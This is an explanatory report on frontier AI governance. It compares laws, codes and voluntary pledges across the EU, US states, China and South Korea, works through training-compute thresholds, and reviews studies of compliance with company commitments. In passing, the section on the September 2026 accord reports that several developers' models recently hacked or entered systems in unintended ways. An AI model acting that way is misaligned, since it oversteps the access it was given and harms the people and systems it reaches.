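# Which rules and voluntary schemes for frontier AI are actually used, and how they compare across countries

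## What counts as taking part, and which rules exist

Frontier AI governance is the collection of laws, codes, agreements and promises that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Most of it is recent. China's regulators brought in binding rules for public generative AI services in August 2023. Sixteen companies made joint safety promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's rules for model developers began to apply in August 2025, California's in January 2026, and South Korea's three weeks later. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and the federal government relies instead on a voluntary testing scheme and a one-page accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

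Some of these instruments carry fines, while others have no penalties. They also differ in whether they apply to companies that never agreed to them or only to those that chose to join. Comparing them requires first deciding whose participation to count and what taking part means.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Because the definition is relative, a model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by the next winter, but legislators have to fix in advance which models a law covers. Several legislatures therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually given as a power of ten such as 10^26. In Executive Order 14409, President Donald Trump instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered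 frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). EU lawmakers avoid the word "frontier" and write of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Because these definitions differ, a model can meet one and not another.

A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's model is not a frontier developer, no matter how many customers use the assistant. Most duties in frontier laws fall on OpenAI rather than the insurer.

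Any list of frontier developers is a judgement and will change over time. For late 2026, eleven companies make a reasonable denominator for measuring participation. Five are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. xAI, which makes Grok, now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and appears under either name in lists of signatories. Five are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI and ByteDance. One is European, Mistral AI of Paris. There is a case for adding Baidu and Tencent in China, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which train large models but matter more as suppliers of computing to other companies.

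### From binding law to declaration

The instruments fall into five types, and the differences between them come down to what a company may refuse.

A developer may not refuse to follow a binding law, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this was the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models.

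A code backed by law is a document that companies may sign to show that they meet a legal duty, which binds them whether or not they sign. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act. The OECD entry *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls it a "co-regulatory instrument". Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. It still had to comply with the AI Act from 2 August of that year (Euronews, 2025), and lost only a convenient way of proving that it complied.

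In a voluntary agreement, a company gives a government something it could lawfully withhold. For example, under Executive Order 14409, a developer may let federal agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

A company pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law requires and no authority enforces. Six companies made such a pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising outside audits and stronger internal controls, with no penalties attached (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Stan gives the document's title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

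Governments, sometimes joined by companies, sign international declarations that set out shared aims but create no legal duties. The newest large one is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which six countries and ten companies signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Some instruments could fit more than one type. The September accord is better labelled a pledge than an agreement with a government, even though Trump signed it, because the companies promised to make internal changes and hire auditors, and gave the government nothing. The same commitment can also appear in more than one type of instrument. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

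### Uptake, and why a count of signatures misleads

In this report, uptake means participation, judged by who joined out of those who could have, what they handed over, who checked it, and what happened when someone fell short.

News reports usually answer only the "who joined" half of the opening question. The EU code's list of signatories shrank between April and September 2026, but nothing changed among the eleven frontier developers. Euronews reported some 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 in April 2026, and the Commission listed 21 in September. The eight names that disappeared belonged to little-known organisations such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one new name was added. At both dates, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed the whole code, xAI had signed one of its three chapters,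 and Meta and the five Chinese companies had not signed. Including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Baidu and Tencent barely changes the share of full signatories, from four out of eleven to six out of sixteen.

The White House accord has six signatories, including all five American frontier developers: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sixth is Nvidia. The EU code has 21 signatories, but only four frontier developers have signed it in full, and the Paris Call has ten companies, three of them frontier developers. The total number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier developers take part, since the accord has the fewest signatories but the most frontier developers. This doesn't make the accord stronger than the EU code, which is backed by a law with fines, whereas the accord relies on goodwill.

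Similar-looking schemes differ in how much participants provide. A company that signs a declaration provides only a signature. One that takes part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 group of large economies, provides a written account of its practices. The first round produced 25 of these, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A company that opens an unreleased model to government testers provides much more. The Hiroshima total needs the same caution as the EU one. The OECD (2026) designed the framework's second version, launched in May, to bring in more small and medium-sized firms, so the next count could rise sharply even if no more frontier developers take part.

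Even legally binding rules can involve less checking than expected. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil-society groups complained that the most demanding EU obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. These groups want stricter enforcement, but their point holds for most of the instruments in the table below, where the developer writes the document and outsiders rarely have the means to test it. In the United States, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary testing framework, so outsiders can hardly assess whether developers comply with it.

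Consequences range from none to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU AI Act. Japan has an AI statute but sits near the bottom of that range because the law carries no monetary penalties, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The question about consequences is also the hardest of the four to answer from outside. If a regulator has never fined anyone, the companies may all have complied or the regulator may not have looked, and only the answer to the question about checking can show which.

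### The instruments and their dates

Several laws take effect in stages, so their start dates need some care. Japan's act came partly into force in June 2025 and fully that September, according to the OECD. Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois will require certain disclosures to the state and protections for whistleblowers from January 2027. The duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. In the EU, the duties on models took effect twelve months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaches. The table is ordered by the date each entry first takes effect.

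| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Legal force | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | China | Binding rules | 15 August 2023 | In force |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | International | Company pledge | 21 May 2024 | Still open-ended; no enforcing body |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7, through the OECD | Voluntary reporting on an international code of conduct | 7 February 2025 | Version 2.0 since May 2026; the OECD takes reports on a rolling basis |
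| AI Promotion Act | Japan | Binding law, no fines | 4 June 2025 in part; 1 September 2025 in full | In force |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | EU | Code backed by law | Published 10 July 2025 | 21 full signatories on the September list, plus xAI for one chapter |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | EU | Binding law | 2 August 2025 | In force; Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents |
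| Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | California | Binding law | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Binding law | 22 January 2026 | In force; most fines deferred |
| Executive Order 14409 | US federal | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | 2 June 2026 | In effect; no plan in August to publish the testing framework |
| White House accord | US federal | Company pledge | 29 September 2026 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
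| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | International | Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies |
| Dumfries House Principles | United Kingdom | Company pledge | Reported 4 December 2026 | New |
| RAISE Act | New York | Binding law | 1 January 2027 | Signed and amended; not yet in effect |
| AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Illinois | Binding law | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026; not yet in effect |

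Seven of the fourteen are binding laws or rules, not counting the executive order, which binds only federal agencies. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, and Japan's has no fines. South Korea's act includes safety requirements for frontier models, but the responsible ministry is holding back fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life (Eichen, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, describes this as a grace period under a policy of "minimum regulation". The Korean amendments of July 2026 did not tighten the rules for frontier developers. According to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Edaily, the main changes are that public bodies should consider AI products first when they buy, and that people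 at a disadvantage in using AI should get help. Only the EU, California and China currently have both duties in force for frontier developers and an authority ready to penalise breaches in the ordinary course of things.

American lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as substantially harmonised, and so as a de facto national standard, since a developer of frontier models will operate in all three states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), see the Illinois law as adding to an emerging patchwork, because it alone requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. New York's law also differs, in that it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both readings describe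 2027 and 2028 better than the present. As of December 2026, California's law alone is the de facto national standard, if there is one.

The pledges are advancing faster than the laws, at least on paper. The ten Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III had hosted in Scotland about two months earlier, and their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The White House accord had no timetable when the companies signed it, but gained one in early December. Each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December, a day before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. These promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to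 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

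## Which developers and models each system covers

A pledge applies to whoever signs it, but a law needs a test for which developers and models it covers, preferably one that a company can apply before it spends heavily on training. The EU, South Korea and the American states mainly use training compute. Executive Order 14409 uses a model's hacking ability, and China's rules depend mainly on whether the public can use the service.

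### The tests

The EU has the lowest compute threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of business users. Lighter duties apply to all general-purpose models, and Commission guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 operations as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose.

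California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so xAI's revenue now counts together with SpaceX's. A start-up whose sales start rising sharply in February can stay in the lower tier until the following January.

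In a late change, lawmakers raised the bill's dollar threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the bill covers.

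New York's amended act uses the same two figures, and Illinois lawmakers followed the same pattern. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The decree adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, so compute alone does not determine whether a system is covered.

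Under Executive Order 14409, coverage depends on a cyber benchmark from the National Security Agency (NSA), not on compute. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The benchmark also tests only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

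China's Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such services. A small chatbot on a recipe site is therefore covered, while even the most capable model in the world is exempt if it stays inside the laboratory. The duties fall on the service provider, even if it did not train the model, so a Chinese insurer with a public claims assistant may have duties that its American counterpart does not.

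### Two models worked through

Developers and outside analysts usually estimate the compute of a training run with a simple approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, then about four more to work backwards through the network and adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so only these active parameters are counted.

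A hypothetical Model A with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens uses 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations in training. Model B has the same number of parameters but only 17 trillion tokens, so it uses 5.1 × 10^25. Each trillion tokens adds 3 × 10^24 operations for a model of this size, which means it crosses the EU's threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens and California's after about 33 trillion.

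| System | Test | Model A (1.2 × 10^26) | Model B (5.1 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| California | Above 10^26; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Yes | No |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | California's pattern | Yes | No |
| South Korea | 10^26, plus conditions on technology and risk | If it meets the other conditions | No |
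| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Depends on the NSA's finding | Depends on the NSA's finding |
| China | Public service in mainland China | Only if the public there can use it | Only if the public there can use it |

The EU's training-compute threshold can miss important models. DeepSeek-V3, among the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

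### Which operations count, and who owes the duties

The table leaves out any training after pretraining, the first long run over text. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. California counts all of this, along with any other "material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier model.

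Model B can therefore become a frontier model after its release if further training uses another 4.9 × 10^25 operations. A second pretraining run of 17 trillion tokens would be enough, even though neither run exceeds the threshold alone. Reinforcement learning could also do it, but Model B would have to generate roughly 12 trillion tokens and train on each of them once, since generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six.

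Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the count also includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. This matters for distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Suppose Model A writes 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Writing the text took Model A another 10^25, which brings the total to 1.6 × 10^25 and puts it above the threshold. California's list doesn't mention synthetic data, and the small model would be far below the state's threshold anyway.

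The laws also differ on what happens when one company modifies another's model. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations. An insurer that fine-tunes Model A on its own claims records would use far less, so the fine-tuning would not make it a frontier developer. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than about a third of the original compute. For Model A that would be 4 × 10^25 operations, so the insurer would not count as the provider there either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts California's focus on developers with SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would also have put duties on computing providers and auditors.

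A company counts as a frontier developer in California once it has trained, or started to train, one frontier model. Most of its duties, however, apply only to its frontier models. It must publish a transparency report when it releases one and must report critical safety incidents that involve one. For its other models, the law encourages incident reports but doesn't require them. The EU's systemic-risk duties also apply model by model, but their threshold is ten times lower.

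### Anthropic's training figures

This distinction matters because some leading models fall below 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining; covering pretraining alone could have made it misleading. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed this. California also adds up the computing across successive versions of a model, and it is less clear that Anthropic did. If the company built one Claude model by training an earlier one further, and counted only the later training, the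 legal total could be above the threshold while the published figure is below it.

Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer, so it must still publish a safety framework. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and some of its models may exceed the computing threshold even if most do not. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the backslashN thread, guesses that the models above it include Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5. But unless inherited computing changes the totals, California does not require a transparency report for most of the Claude models of 2026, or an incident report if one of them gets out of control. Anthropic published detailed reports on its models before the law existed and can continue to do so, but reports on those models would be voluntary.

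The same disclosure changes much less in the EU. A Claude model trained with half the compute of California's threshold would be in the same position as Model B, at five times the EU's threshold. Only a model trained with less than a tenth of California's threshold would avoid the EU's presumption, and the Commission could still designate it.

### The case for compute as a legal trigger, and the case against

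Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because developers know it early. They have to plan a training run and pay for the chips months ahead, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. A number of operations is also less open to dispute than a phrase like "high-impact capabilities". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also links compute to risk, since larger training runs have produced more capable models, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, help attackers as well as legitimate users. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such runs.

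California's law also favours simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces these criteria, which the state's technology department must consider when it reviews the definitions each year.

Compute does well on the first two and, on recent evidence, poorly on the third, because it is hard to dispute only for someone who has the developer's logs. Before Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov estimated that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. Nesov now thinks several of them were probably below it. If a close observer can misjudge whether a well-known family of models crosses the threshold, a regulator without access to the developer's records could easily do the same.

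A more basic objection is that training a model to the same capability takes less and less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match Model A with 2 × 10^25 operations after one year and 3.3 × 10^24 after two. A model equal to A would fall below California's threshold in about five weeks and the EU's in about 17 months. The best models will be more capable by then, but the abilities that worried lawmakers when they chose the thresholds will be available in models below them.

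In the LessWrong thread, backslashN takes Anthropic's figures as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computing. Nesov gives a more measured reply, that the amount of compute the dangerous capabilities need is what matters. I think this is the better reading for domestic law as well. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. Efficiency gains make a fixed threshold outdated, but a lower threshold could still separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

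Distillation and newer training methods are harder to address by lowering the compute threshold. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and long reinforcement learning, which regulators' compute counts often leave out. A distilled model can get much of its ability from compute that isn't included in its own total.

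Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it brings more models under the rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those will be well behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower it, so a single fixed threshold can cover too many ordinary models while missing some of the best.

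A law can also use a developer's spending or revenue, instead of compute, to decide whom it covers. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute test, which would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. New York's original bill also had a $5 million spending test, meant for models distilled from larger ones. Auditors can check spending and revenue more easily than computing operations, but neither measures how dangerous a model is, and a revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, combines several tests of size, including valuation, research spending, revenue, compute and staff, with a separate capability requirement.

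Testing capability directly comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and it would catch an efficient or distilled model. But the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that the result depends on how much computing an AI agent may use during the test. Raising the usual caps changed the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Whoever sets the cap therefore partly decides which models qualify, and outsiders can't see that choice if the benchmark is classified. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies set voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

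Compute still seems the best first filter, because companies can't get as clear an answer from any other test before training starts, but it is a poor final filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* itself recommended that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. California could also close much of the gap that Anthropic's figures exposed without changing its threshold, by requiring each large frontier developer to report on its most capable models, regardless of how much compute they used.

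Such a change would need a new law, since the attorney general lost the power to adjust the definitions. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act. California's technology department can only recommend changes, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department's task includes keeping the definition of a frontier developer aimed at companies "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced that a separate state report of November 2026 recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

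## Joint safety pledges by AI companies

In the United States, public promises came before laws for frontier developers. In July 2023, two and a half years before California's law took effect, seven companies announced eight commitments at the White House. Several similar pledges have followed. A president or summit host brings executives together to agree on a short text, and each company then decides how to carry it out and how much to publish.

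The table covers the three pledges that matter most for frontier developers. The fourth column is based on the eleven frontier developers of late 2026, some of which barely existed in 2023.

| Pledge | Convener | Signatories | Frontier developers, out of eleven | What companies agreed to make public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biden administration | 16 by July 2024 | 4 | Reports on their models' abilities and limits | Nobody |
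| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16, later 20 | 7 | A safety framework | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump administration, using Mark Zuckerberg's draft | 6 | 5 | A roadmap for technical controls | An auditor that each company hires |

Only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu AI, has signed any of the three, though Chinese companies have joint safety commitments of their own.

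### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), they promised to test their systems for security, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

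The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it didn't cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A company well behind its rivals could have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying to them. The September version applied to new models more powerful than the company's own best. Signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

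The White House also set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each to all 16 companies, which produced 480 cases. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

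The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

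The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their source, averaging 92%. Half of them made no audio or image models and passed by default, but the other half still averaged 84%, higher than for any other commitment.

The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for this commitment, and the other two, Google and Amazon, can have met at most one each. Together, the companies therefore met at most 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results, and only the lower figure fits the scores they describe.

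A score of zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their most valuable files, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. The study is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could confirm than to what companies did. About 17 months after the first signing, an outsider could confirm roughly half of what the average company had promised.

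The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption makes some child sexual exploitation on its platforms impossible to detect. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models directly.

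Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define precisely what would count as keeping them, and that different kinds of company make different promises. They also proposed that, after about six months, signatories publish a report on what they had done, including what they had changed because of the pledge.

### Seoul and the promised frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 partly met the first of these recommendations by committing each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

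By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. xAI's framework was still a draft. The 12 included all five American frontier developers but not Mistral or Zhipu AI, the other two frontier developers that had signed.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and gave scores between 8% and 35%. This test was much stricter than the one Wang and colleagues used, so the lower scores don't mean that companies kept their Seoul promises less well. But one of the most common gaps was in a central part of the Seoul text, as companies generally failed to say which capabilities would make them pause development.

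### The accord of September 2026

The September 2026 accord is mostly about who inside a company checks that its plans work, whereas Stelling and colleagues judged the plans themselves. The accord began with Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whose company had refused to sign the EU code the year before. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for President Xi Jinping of China, where Zuckerberg sat beside House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Stan reports that neither company signed.

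Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had recently done.
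2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial reporting in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee that receives reports from both. But a listed company's auditor follows standards the company didn't write, and investors can read its opinion. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own directors. The 2023 commitments at least included a promise to report to the public.

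The accord does little to meet the other recommendations by Wang and colleagues. Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, signed the same text as Anthropic. The text doesn't specify what a satisfactory control would be, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. They were already taking or had already promised some of the measures, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. As in 2023, it will be hard to tell which practices the pledge brought about.

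Trump called the accord, which carries no penalties, "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Asked about AI that causes harm, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which is one of the few legal ways to punish a company that publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't provide it.

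### What the signatories have done since

Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. The job went to a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force ordered a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has also told developers to report incidents.

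On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Besides forming an internal team and hiring an auditor, each company is to announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan reports that the companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance by that date.

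Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The company also writes those standards itself. An auditor could help draft them, but would then be assessing its own work.

Reporters disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, as calling the accord itself "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is more accurate, since no law requires any of the steps. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them.

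### The case for liability and regulation

The accord has defenders. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. A company can also change its own controls much faster than Congress can pass a law.

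Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" just after several developers had disclosed hacking incidents involving their own models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's reasoning is that a developer that rushes out an unsafe model gets the customers, while much of the harm falls on the public if something goes wrong. The accord adds people inside the company who may object, but it doesn't change that incentive. Liability would give the developer a reason to be careful, even without inspections, because it would have to pay for the damage.

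Liability has weaknesses too. It works only after someone has been hurt and can prove who caused it, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. American law is also unsettled, since Congress has written no specific rules on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Even so, the prospect of lawsuits already has some effect. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Breaking a promise under the accord carries no comparable direct financial risk.

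Some critics worry that pledges will become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published shortly before the accord, argues that voluntary rules were only meant to be temporary. Treating them as a lasting solution could lead to a decade of commitments with no accountability.

The Seoul frameworks are the best evidence that a pledge can lead to law. By the time California made them compulsory, this type of document already existed, so lawmakers could copy it and companies could not easily claim it was impossible to produce.

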